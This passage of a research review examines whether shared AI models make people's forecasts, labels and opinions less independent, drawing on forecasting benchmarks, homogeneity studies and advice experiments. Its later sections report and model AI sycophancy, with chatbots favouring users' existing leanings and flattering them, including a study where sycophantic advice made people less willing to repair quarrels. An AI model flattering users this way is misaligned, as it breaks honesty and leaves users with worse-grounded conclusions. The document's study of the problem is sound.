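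Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise is too strong, since even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Spiro's accuracy figures imply that two models' forecasts on the same question typically differed by 25 to 29 percentage points. They also imply that averaging the three forecasts would have improved accuracy, giving a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best single model. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, which is far better than either.

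All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, so their combined forecast would have been 11 points too high. The correlation does not include this shared bias.

These models date from 2024, and AI forecasters have become much more accurate since. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a 2026 announcement by the benchmark's organisers, reports the same trend when AI systems are compared with elite human forecasters.

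Models can become more accurate without their errors becoming independent. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared five leading models and one specially trained model on forecasting questions from 2025, and found that the strongest of the leading models made very similar predictions. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its predictions correlated least with the others. Adding forecasters indiscriminately does not help. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals.

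### Questions with many good answers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests with no single right answer from records of real chatbot use and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. Using embeddings, they found that answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some overlaps were word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertising copy for phone cases.

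Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this paper's baseline in September 2026. With their stricter baseline, much, but not all, of the measured similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had asked models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. When a model labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied, about 90 per cent contained the river, 3 per cent involved weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. One dominant image is, if anything, less varied than two, but the rarer images show that the models can produce alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried themselves.

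People have also long used a river as a metaphor for time, and neither paper compares the models with people. Parikh's census does, for simpler questions. For 20 of its categories, earlier researchers had recorded the first answer that came to mind for each student in an American group. The most common answer made up an average of 36 per cent of the students' responses and 69 per cent of the models'. Parikh then gave each model a single vote, so that repeated answers from one model could not inflate the result. In the 14 categories with full records, the effective number of distinct answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

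Since this method only counts identical words, it avoids the dispute over embeddings. It also shows which common answers the models rarely give. Orange was the first fruit that 14 per cent of the students thought of, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. The one clear exception was countries, where 66 per cent of the students named the United States and the models spread their answers over several countries. The students answered around 2004 and under a slightly different procedure, and naming a tree is not really a conclusion. Still, the loss of common second choices resembles the problem in the town, where a consideration that a fair number of people would have raised goes missing.

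Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied answers closer to the kind people use to form opinions. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 wordings for each topic. They split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the effective number of distinct claims per topic. The models averaged about 940 without web search and about 1,600 with passages from web pages added to the prompt. The top 40 Google results for each topic contained about 3,110.

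The variety of claims rose over three years in every family of models except Qwen, but the search results still contained at least 18.7 per cent more variety than GPT-5, the most varied model. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local topics matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia.

The comparison with forty web pages is generous to web search, since hardly anyone reads that many, and most people who search for a topic probably open the same few results. A single user also doesn't see replies to 200 wordings of a question, so the study measures the variety a model can supply to a whole population of users. How much of that variety reaches them depends on whether rare claims appear in ordinary answers or only in replies to unusual prompts. The study also counts false claims along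 with true ones, so more variety is not necessarily better.

### Why models resemble one another

Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture could all contribute to the similarity. The most obvious of these is the data, since the major models learn from much of the same public text. Even before training as assistants, four open models that Parikh examined tended to give higher probability to the answers that later dominated. Among about six popular answers in each category, they gave the most common one the highest probability in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

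The census's most common answers averaged 63 per cent of the total. They would have averaged 12 per cent if models drew answers in proportion to word frequency. Word frequency alone therefore does not explain why these answers dominate, so something must strengthen the initial preference.

Many researchers suspect that answers become more alike because of preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people, or programs imitating them, rate highly. Suppose that ten metaphors are equally good but the rating program scores one about a river slightly higher. Repeated training then pushes the model towards that metaphor. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The ratings of such programs matched average human ratings less well when people considered the answers similarly good.

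In Parikh's tests, however, most of the change came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies. One open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the census's most common answer 23 per cent of the time before this stage and 54 per cent after it. Preference training and further reinforcement learning raised the figure only to 57 per cent. Part of the jump may have come from the model learning to answer questions at all. The intermediate versions needed for the comparison were available for only three model lines, so preference training could matter more in commercial models. Reasoning before answering also made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where Parikh could switch it off.

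More accurate models also tend to share more errors. In Kim and colleagues' collection of 71 models, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often on questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the collection of 349 models, accuracy added less (about 5 points) than a shared company (7) or a shared architecture (8).

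More accurate models could give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong, without influencing one another. Suppose that two weak models are both wrong on 20 questions out of 100 and give the same wrong answer on 10 of them. After improving, they are both wrong on only 8 and give the same wrong answer on 7. The rate of identical answers when both are wrong has risen from 50 to 88 per cent, although the number of identical wrong answers has fallen from 10 to 7. In this example, the careless mistakes have disappeared, and those that remain are mostly on trick questions or questions with a faulty answer key.

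The other possibility is that the best models are accurate because their developers use the same data and methods, which also give the models the same gaps. Kim and colleagues' analysis cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters to users because trick questions would have misled many people anyway, but a gap from shared data could spread an error to people who would not otherwise have made it.

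### From a model's answers to people's conclusions

None of these comparisons includes users, so they cannot show whether people adopt the models' answers. Suppose the errors in a model's replies correlate at 0.91, as on the Fermi problems, and its users' own errors are just as large but independent. If each user gives the model half the weight, the errors in their conclusions correlate at about 0.45. If each gives it a fifth of the weight, the correlation is about 0.05. The same model could therefore leave a crowd's conclusions nearly independent or make them heavily dependent. Spiro's other two studies tested for the models' biases in the Metaculus community's forecasts and detected no influence, though they could easily have missed a small one.

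## Experiments on questions with a known answer

Researchers can measure how much people adopt a model's errors by giving them advice on questions with known answers and grading their responses.

Individual judgments can improve without the group's judgment improving, even when no AI is involved. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings, and tracked how much public information each user viewed before forecasting. The more users viewed, the less weight they gave to their private knowledge and the more accurate their own forecasts became. An average of such forecasts contains less private knowledge, which is what a crowd can add to public information. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) similarly argues that information from search engines and business software can improve each person's judgment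 without improving the group's if everyone attends to the same information in the same way. AI advice is also shared information, but it comes as a finished answer.

### Labelling photographs

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, tested AI advice on a task that needs no training. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues describe the experiment in detail in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*. In August 2019, 458 online workers sorted the same 100 photographs into ten classes and earned a dollar plus five cents for each correct answer. At random, 146 were assigned to work alone, 160 to see the class an AI suggested, and 152 to see both that class and how certain the AI was. The AI, an image classifier called Inception v3, is an earlier kind of system than a chatbot and can name a category but cannot give reasons or answer questions.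 It classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

With AI advice, the workers became more accurate individually and their choices became more alike. But they lost part of what Fügener and colleagues call "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI does not. When the researchers simulated groups from the workers' answers, the groups with AI advice did far worse than those without it.

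A person's total score can hide this loss. In an invented example, someone working alone correctly labels 55 of the 77 photographs that the AI gets right and 14 of the 23 that it gets wrong, for a total of 69. With the AI's advice, the same person correctly labels 71 of the first group and 8 of the second, for a total of 79. The total rises by ten because the person gains 16 in the first group and loses only 6 in the second.

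Suppose that a large group votes and that these rates hold for every photograph. Without advice, the correct class gets 71 per cent of the votes where the AI is right and 61 per cent where it is wrong, so the group labels all 100 photographs correctly. With advice, the correct class gets 92 per cent where the AI is right, so the group still labels those 77 photographs correctly. Where the AI is wrong, the correct class gets only 35 per cent, and if most of the remaining votes go to the AI's suggestion, the group mislabels all 23. In that case, advice raises the average individual's accuracy from 69 to 79 per cent but lowers the group's from 100 to 77 per cent.

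Larger crowds have more to fear from wrong advice. Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, showed with a theoretical model and numerical experiments that the harm from wrong advice, relative to the benefit of right advice, increases with the size of the crowd. A simple case shows why. Let people answer yes-or-no questions and be right 60 per cent of the time alone, 80 per cent after right advice and 40 per cent after wrong advice, with errors that are otherwise independent. The majority then does as follows:

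| Size of group | Accuracy without advice | After right advice | After wrong advice | How often advice must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 35% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% | 25% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2% | 98% |

Right advice raises one person's accuracy as much as wrong advice lowers it. For a majority vote of 101 people, right advice adds almost no accuracy, while wrong advice removes nearly all of it. In this example, advice that is right 77 per cent of the time would therefore make the majority vote more accurate in a group of 11 but much less accurate in a group of 101, although every member of both groups would become more accurate.

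In this experiment, AI advice made workers' confidence a poorer guide to who was right, which makes it harder for groups to protect themselves by listening more to members who feel sure. Taudien and colleagues analysed how certain workers felt about each answer on a four-point scale. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised certainty by 0.26 points when the worker's final answer was wrong, but by only 0.11 when it was right. The gap in certainty between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.56 to 0.40 points.

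Showing how certain the AI was widened the gap again, to 0.67 points. But workers who saw this accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions, including correct ones, and showing it did little to preserve the knowledge that the AI lacked.

### Forecasting with a chatbot

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a language model they could question. In November 2023, 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the closing value of a US transport share index, the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean, and the computing power of the bitcoin network.

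The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models available. In one group, the researchers instructed the model to follow the practices of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the other, they instructed it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts. All participants had to send the model at least one message, but they could otherwise use it as much or as little as they liked.

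When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo the six questions directly, the careful version's answers were off by 4 to 55 per cent. The biased version overestimated every time, by 13 to 471 per cent.

To compare questions with different units, the researchers divided each person's error by the SD of the control group's errors on that question. Lower figures are better:

| | Control group | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
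|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Error of the median forecast, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average individual error, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the median forecast, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the careful assistant reduced individual error by 24 per cent and the biased one by 28 per cent. People's forecasts also seem to have become more alike. On every question, individual errors varied less with either assistant than in the control group, though this may be partly because fewer people made wild guesses. The median forecast hardly changed with the careful assistant and improved with the biased one, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that the assistants would make the crowds less accurate.

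The bitcoin question explains why the biased assistant produced the most accurate crowd despite giving worse forecasts itself. Many participants appear to have confused the bitcoin network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and entered numbers that were far too low. The median forecast on this question was about 100,000 times higher among users of the biased assistant, whose tendency to overestimate happened to bring them closer to the truth.

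With the bitcoin question excluded, the careful assistant improved both individual forecasts and the median forecast. Users of the biased assistant still had average individual errors 29 per cent below those of the control group, but the error of their median forecast was almost twice the control group's. Taking the median removed about 78 per cent of the average individual error in the control group, 73 per cent with the careful assistant and only 40 per cent with the biased one, probably because the biased assistant pulled its users' forecasts in the same direction.

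This is the experiment's clearest sign that a shared language model can help its users and harm the crowd. The evidence is fragile because the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the results, and the remaining five questions are too few to measure the assistant's shared error well. Schoenegger and colleagues are largely agnostic about the effect on crowds, though they reject the idea that the assistants consistently made them worse.

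The paper's description of the calculation also leaves some doubt about whether the figures for the crowd are errors of the median forecast or medians of individual errors. If they are medians of individual errors, they set an upper limit on the error of the median forecast, because at least half of the individual forecasts must be at least as far from the truth as the median forecast. The crowd's error would be close to this limit if most people erred in the same direction, as users of the biased assistant probably did. The control group's error could be well below its limit, in which case the biased assistant's users did even worse as a crowd, relative to the control group, than the figures suggest.

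The control group also had a chatbot, but one that gave no forecasts, because the researchers wanted all participants to spend similar effort on the questions. The experiment therefore does not show how people with no AI would have done. A good current model would probably resemble the careful assistant more than the biased one.

### Reading lung scans

The two hospital experiments by He and colleagues gave the most favourable results for shared AI advice. Medical trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then judged whether each of 30 scans showed a benign or malignant growth. The AI outlined the growth, estimated the probability that it was malignant and listed seven features, such as its volume and location. The researchers warned trainees who used the AI that it could be wrong, and rewarded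 the best performers with money.

The first experiment divided 336 trainees into four groups, which had the AI during training, during the task, in both phases or in neither. In the second, with 240 trainees, one group had the AI for only the first 15 scans. Another had a reduced version during training, which showed the outline and the probability but not the seven features. A third had no AI. The results of the second experiment cover the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without AI.

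To allow for differences in accuracy, the table below gives a corrected ratio, R. This is the common-error index (how many others in the group made each of a trainee's errors, on average) divided by its expected value for people who err independently on equally hard scans. If members of a group are about equally accurate and q is the group's error rate, the ratio also gives the approximate correlation between two members' errors:

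r = (R − 1) × q/(1 − q).

The committees are majority votes of three trainees from the same group, and the dependence penalty is in percentage points.

| | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Dependence penalty | Corrected ratio | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | | |
| No AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| AI in training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
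| AI during the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| AI in both phases | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | | |
| No AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| AI for the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| Reduced AI in training | 82.4% | 86.1% | 5.8 | 2.1 | 0.24 |

Advice during the task made individuals more accurate and their errors less alike. Voting raised accuracy by 2.7 points among unaided trainees and by 7.1 points among trainees with advice. Committees that had AI in both phases were right on 88.8 per cent of scans, compared with 83.3 per cent for the AI alone, so they could not have just copied it.

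The improvement makes sense because the unaided trainees already shared a serious error. Their committees judged 41.5 per cent of benign scans to be malignant, and advice during the task reduced this to 13.2 per cent. The advice also raised the share of cancers they missed from 17.5 to 21.6 per cent. Overall accuracy rose greatly, but a hospital might judge the change differently, because a missed cancer can do far more harm than a false alarm. With AI in both phases, committees missed only 9.1 per cent of cancers.

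The result was less clear for trainees who had AI only during training. He and colleagues conclude from the higher dependence penalty that such training makes errors more homogeneous, but the corrected ratio and the correlation both fell slightly. The measures can disagree because the ratio and the correlation depend on how often pairs of trainees err together, while a committee's vote also depends on how often a third person errs with them. The penalty can also grow because individual accuracy has improved. Even so, these committees gained only 2.3 points from voting, less than the unaided committees, though their members were individually more accurate.

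The evidence for a rise in the penalty is also weaker than it looks. He and colleagues formed random committees from the same trainees 5,000 times and tested for differences between the resulting distributions. Every comparison was statistically significant, even the one between penalties of 2.3 and 2.0 points. But redrawing committees does not add trainees or scans, so the tests are little help in predicting whether a new experiment would find the same difference. The second experiment is better evidence of a rise, since it also found a small one, from 5.2 to 5.8 points, with the reduced AI in training.

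Trainees who had the AI for only the first 15 scans did much better on the remaining scans than trainees who had never had it, so they had learned something they could use without it. Their common-error index was much lower, 18.4 compared with 31.9, but the correction removes this difference, and the ratio rises slightly from 1.8 to 1.9.

That rise doesn't mean that their errors became more dependent, because the ratio's maximum is higher when errors are rarer. If everyone in a group made identical errors, the ratio would be 1/q, which is 4.5 at the unaided group's error rate and 8.1 at the lower error rate of trainees with early AI help. The correlation, whose maximum is 1 in both groups, fell from 0.23 to 0.12.

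He and colleagues suggest that trainees who used the AI during the task compared its reading of a scan with their own and each refined an individual way of judging, whereas those who trained with AI came to judge scans in more similar ways. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not measure how the trainees reasoned.

### Why the results differ

If advice only ever moves people toward the AI's answer, it can raise a group's score only on questions that the AI gets right and the unaided group would get wrong, and lower it only on questions where the reverse is true. The overall effect depends on how many questions of each kind there are and how often the advice changes the group's answer to them.

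In the first hospital experiment, unaided committees were wrong on an average of about nine of the 30 scans and the AI was wrong on five, so following the AI could correct more errors than it introduced. If, hypothetically, the simulated crowds in the photograph experiment could correctly label 95 of the 100 images without help, following the AI could have corrected at most five labels and would have put at least 18 correct ones at risk.

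The unaided trainees probably had so much to gain partly because they had all just learned the subject from the same lecture, and because the workshop videos all featured the same instructor. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 even without AI, so combining three trainees' answers helped little. The groups that judged news stories in the experiment Lu and colleagues analysed also had little to lose, and the AI label helped them overall.

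Questions with many options can give an unaided crowd a larger advantage over its members. Suppose 40 per cent of people choose the correct one of ten classes and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, so that each wrong class gets under 7 per cent. The most common answer is correct, although most people are wrong. If a quarter of the crowd copies the same wrong suggestion, the suggested class draws level with the correct one. The advice does harm by concentrating errors that would otherwise be spread across several classes. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a growth is malignant, everyone who is wrong already gives the same answer.

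How often people override wrong advice also matters. Trainees who had AI only during the task overrode it in 67 per cent of cases where it was wrong and 23 per cent of cases where it was right. In the second experiment, the figures were 76 and 14 per cent. An average of 67 per cent would protect a large group's vote on all five scans only if the overrides were spread fairly evenly across the scans.

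The override rate also does not measure how many people the AI misled. A trainee who disagrees with a wrong suggestion may have noticed the mistake, or may have kept an opinion formed without the AI. To measure the harm, researchers would need to compare accuracy on those five scans with and without the AI. The 67 per cent is close to the unaided trainees' accuracy on all 30 scans, but the five might have been unusually hard or easy.

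Other people resist wrong AI advice less. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson ran four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images, and a substantial share followed wrong AI recommendations. Liel and Zalmanson attribute this partly to social pressure, because people treat an algorithm as a legitimate authority in the workplace. The hospital trainees had a financial incentive and an explicit warning, and they could see the scan while considering the advice. The workers who labelled photographs for Fügener and colleagues also had money at stake and could see the image, so an incentive and a visible image may help but do not guarantee that a crowd will retain its members' individual knowledge.

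People making estimates and forecasts can give advice partial weight rather than accept or reject it outright, so the amount of weight matters more. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper with three laboratory experiments, points out that an AI's opinion can be overrepresented in the consensus because each expert has good reason to use it. If ten forecasters each give the AI half the weight, their average gives it 50 per cent and each forecaster's own view only 5 per cent. This does little harm if the AI is very accurate. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment without the bitcoin question, the careful and biased assistants both reduced individual error, but only the careful one reduced the crowd's error.

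Group size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. He and colleagues combined three people at a time, and groups that small benefit from almost any advice that helps their members. Fügener and colleagues found the harm in larger groups. A larger group of trainees might lose more from the AI's five errors or correct them more reliably, depending on whether most trainees overrode the AI on each scan. He and colleagues could test this with their existing answers by forming groups of 83 instead of three.

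## Experiments on opinions, choices and ideas

Views on a wealth tax and decisions about how much to give a stranger can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers can still measure whether people who consult a model on such questions become more alike, but they usually can't tell whether the group becomes less accurate. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, talking to an AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In the other, people's opinions spread out slightly, if at all.

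### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans online and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a share fund, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes but also cause inflation. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to chat with an AI for a few minutes before deciding, or to chat with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

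Even the ordinary version of the AI tended to raise more points in favour of the participant's leaning than against it. The researchers listed considerations for and against each choice and had another model note which ones the AI raised in 10,019 conversations. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations raised supported the participant's leaning. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy, and many worry that it pushes people further towards what they already favoured.

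In this experiment, the average choices of the two camps were 1.03 SDs apart when people decided alone. An ordinary chat with the AI narrowed the gap by 0.22 SDs, or about a fifth, and both camps moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was distinguishable from chance in only ten, even by a lenient standard. In the more sycophantic chats, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was only 0.03 SDs smaller than without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

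Few experts predicted this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how an ordinary chat would affect the gap if the AI was sycophantic. About 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. The researchers had just asked them how sycophantic the AI would be, which may have brought that danger to mind.

The survey also defined the outcome differently for the three yes-or-no choices among the thirty decisions, using people's certainty instead of their choice. With that definition, the gap narrowed by about 0.14 SDs instead of 0.22. The smaller figure is probably safer, because random switching can narrow a gap in yes-or-no choices even if nobody has learned anything. Suppose 90 per cent of one camp and 10 per cent of the other would say yes. If a tenth of the people in each camp switch at random, the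 figures become 82 and 18 per cent.

Wavering can't explain everything, because people's errors on the seven tasks with a right answer were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after an ordinary chat. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the AI stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing considerations, while the length of the chat made no difference. These are correlations within the experiment, but they suggest that people moved because of what the AI told them rather than because the chat gave them time to think.

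Confidence was a poor guide to how much people's positions had changed. On tasks without a right answer, people felt surer of their choices after an ordinary chat, and surer still after a more sycophantic one, even though the sycophantic chat hardly changed the camps' positions.

### What the gap leaves out

Conlon and Schwardmann report how the chats changed the gap between the camps, but not how they changed the total variance of people's choices, which can only be roughly estimated from their figures. If the camps are of equal size and the overall SD without AI is 1, the gap contributes (1.03/2)², or about 0.26, to the variance, and differences within the camps contribute the other 0.74. After an ordinary chat, the gap contributes only about 0.16. If the differences within the camps stay the same, the total variance falls by 10 per cent and the SD by 5 per cent. A rise of 13 or 14 per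 cent in the variance within the camps would cancel this fall.

The gap also stays the same when both camps shift equally in the same direction. In the five financial tasks, people who leaned towards higher answers chose 0.17 SDs lower after an ordinary chat, and people who leaned towards lower answers also chose slightly lower. A lower answer meant, for example, putting less money into shares or forecasting smaller gains in the stock market. If the camps were the same size, the average answer would have fallen by about a tenth of an SD. The researchers did not test this average, and finance was only one of six ways in which they grouped the tasks, so the fall could be due to chance.

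A shift of that size, if real, would matter much more to a crowd than to a person. It would be about ten times the random error in the average of 10,000 people's answers. For most of these tasks, nobody could say whether the shift was an improvement.

The chats may also have been more uniform than those in ordinary life. The researchers supplied an opening message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning, and participants edited it only about 14 per cent of the time. Two participants with the same leaning therefore usually sent the same first message. People at home write their own questions, which might bring them more varied advice.

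### Sixty-five policy proposals

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate their support for policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed the topic of their proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

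The researchers wanted to know whether models change people's minds in the same way as a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other. Pollsters record the citizens' opinions before and after. Four earlier polls in the United States had covered the same 65 proposals.

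On average, the models and the polls moved opinion in similar directions. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with a model. The researchers found no such pattern among those who talked about travel.

The standard deviation of opinions had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls, but after conversations with a model it rose by 0.11 points on the proposals about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and by 0.10 points on those about chatbots. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls, but it hardly changed after the conversations.

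A rise of 0.1 is small, about 3 per cent if the SD started at 3 points. The rise was clear when the researchers compared the same people before and after, but the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Answering a question twice may by itself make people use a little more of the scale. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that talking to a model doesn't draw political opinions together as a deliberative poll does, but only weak evidence that it pushes them apart.

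The change in average opinion matters at least as much for independence as the change in spread. People's opinions didn't become more alike, but they moved in a common direction, as the guesses at the cattle show did after the man at the gate gave his tip. Hewitt and colleagues regard the direction as a good sign because it resembles the effect of informed discussion. That seems reasonable, although the comparison can't reveal a consideration missing from both the models' answers and the briefing material.

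The researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models influenced people, although participants rated some models as more accurate, compelling or enjoyable than others. If the models do have the same influence, people gain little independence by using different ones. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

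### How both results can hold

The rise in the second experiment could be due to chance, in which case the two results don't conflict. But even if it is real, the same conversations could produce both results by narrowing the gap between two camps while increasing the variation within each. For example, two lukewarm supporters of a wealth tax might hear different arguments from the model, after which one becomes an enthusiast and the other nearly changes sides. If the gap narrowed by as much as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and the variance within each camp grew by 23 per cent, the overall SD would rise by about 3 per cent. That is roughly the size of the rise in DeliberationBench if opinions had an SD of 3 points.

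Neither paper reports both measures. The first does not report total variance, and the second reports the gap between parties but not the gap between people who initially supported a proposal and those who initially opposed it. Each team could calculate its missing figure from the answers it already has.

The questions also differed in how settled people's views were likely to be. Few of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants probably had settled views on how a horse trainer should divide 100 hours between two horses, whereas many Americans have argued about taxes for years. A rational person gives advice less weight the surer they already are. If their own estimate and the AI's are both uncertain by 20 points, they should give each half the weight. If their own is uncertain by only 5 points and the AI's still by 20, they should give the AI's about 6 per cent.

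Some evidence supports this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. Conlon and Schwardmann's own results offer less support. When they used certainty as the measure instead of yes-or-no choices, the gap narrowed by 0.18 SDs on tasks with a right answer and by 0.13 SDs on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If firm opinions protected people from the AI's influence, the matters of taste and value among the thirty tasks might have shown a clearer difference, although many of those were unfamiliar too.

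The participants also had different reasons for talking to the AI. In the first experiment, they had to make a choice, often with a little money at stake. Hewitt and colleagues encouraged their participants to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. People who put a vague opinion into words may discover that they hold it more strongly than they thought.

### Sycophancy preserves differences

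In a deliberative poll, people with opposing views object to each other's arguments. A user hears fewer objections from a model that mostly agrees with them, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this may be why the conversations in their study did not narrow disagreement. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this more directly by comparing two chats that differed only in how strongly the AI supported the user. Most of the narrowing of disagreement disappeared in the more sycophantic chat.

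Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a simple model. Two users start with different estimates, and the AI has an estimate of its own. Before answering, it shifts that estimate by an amount β towards the user's side. The users expect flattery, so they subtract the shift they are used to, β₀, and give the remainder a weight w. The gap between them changes by

w × [2(β − β₀) − initial gap].

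Suppose two users start with estimates of 70 and 30, and the AI's own estimate is 50, but it shifts its answer 10 points towards each user's view. It tells one user 60 and the other 40. Both expect this much flattery, so both conclude that the AI's real estimate is 50. If they give that estimate a weight of one quarter, they end up at 65 and 35, as they would have with an honest adviser, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30.

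Sycophancy keeps users' views apart only to the extent that they don't expect it. If the AI shifts its answer by 20 points but users expect a shift of 10, they end up at 67.5 and 32.5, so the gap shrinks only from 40 to 35. For the gap to stay at 40, the shift would have to be 20 points larger than users expect, which is half the initial gap.

One result fits this account. An ordinary chat narrowed the gap by 0.26 SDs among participants who used AI at least weekly, and were presumably familiar with how it responds, compared with 0.10 SDs among the others. But frequent users might also trust AI more, which would have the same effect.

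Conlon and Schwardmann do not discuss it, but the model also implies that the AI's answers to both users contain its own estimate, along with any error in it, however much it flatters them. Suppose the right figure is 50 but the AI's estimate is 60, and its flattery exceeds what users expect by 20 points. The users then end up at 72.5 and 32.5. They are still 40 points apart, as they were before they asked, but their conclusions are not independent, because the AI's error has raised both by 2.5 points.

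The same could happen with the bypass. An agreeable model might talk to supporters about the time they would save and to opponents about the noise. The two groups would disagree as much as before, and neither would hear that new roads attract more traffic. A researcher who measured only the spread of opinion would conclude that the model had no effect.

Some differences aren't worth preserving either. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI was prompted to do the opposite. If both parties to a quarrel consult an agreeable model, each may come away surer of being in the right. (The experiment had no group without AI, so it does not show whether ordinary use makes quarrels worse.)

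Models do not seem to be getting more sycophantic. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024. Their participants also found the more sycophantic chat slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If that is typical, companies have little to gain from adding more flattery, so growing sycophancy is unlikely to soon eliminate the convergence seen in the experiment.

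### Moral choices

Eight of the thirty tasks involved a moral or social trade-off, such as whether to cooperate with a stranger, how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, and whether to tell a customer that an investment is poor. In these tasks, an ordinary chat narrowed the gap between the camps by 0.07 standard deviations (margin of error about ±0.14), compared with 0.16 in the other tasks. This result is consistent with no convergence on the moral and social tasks, but also with as much convergence as on the others.

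The separate figures for the two camps hint that both moved in the same direction. In six of the eight tasks, the higher answer was the more generous, cooperative or honest one. After an ordinary chat, people leaning towards the higher answer moved up by 0.03 SDs and people leaning towards the lower answer moved up by 0.10. With the more sycophantic version, the figures were 0.14 and 0.06. Only the 0.14 is statistically significant by the usual standard. If the pattern is real, the AI made people on both sides a little kinder, at least towards strangers in an experiment. Their moral choices would then share a new influence, even if many would welcome the change.

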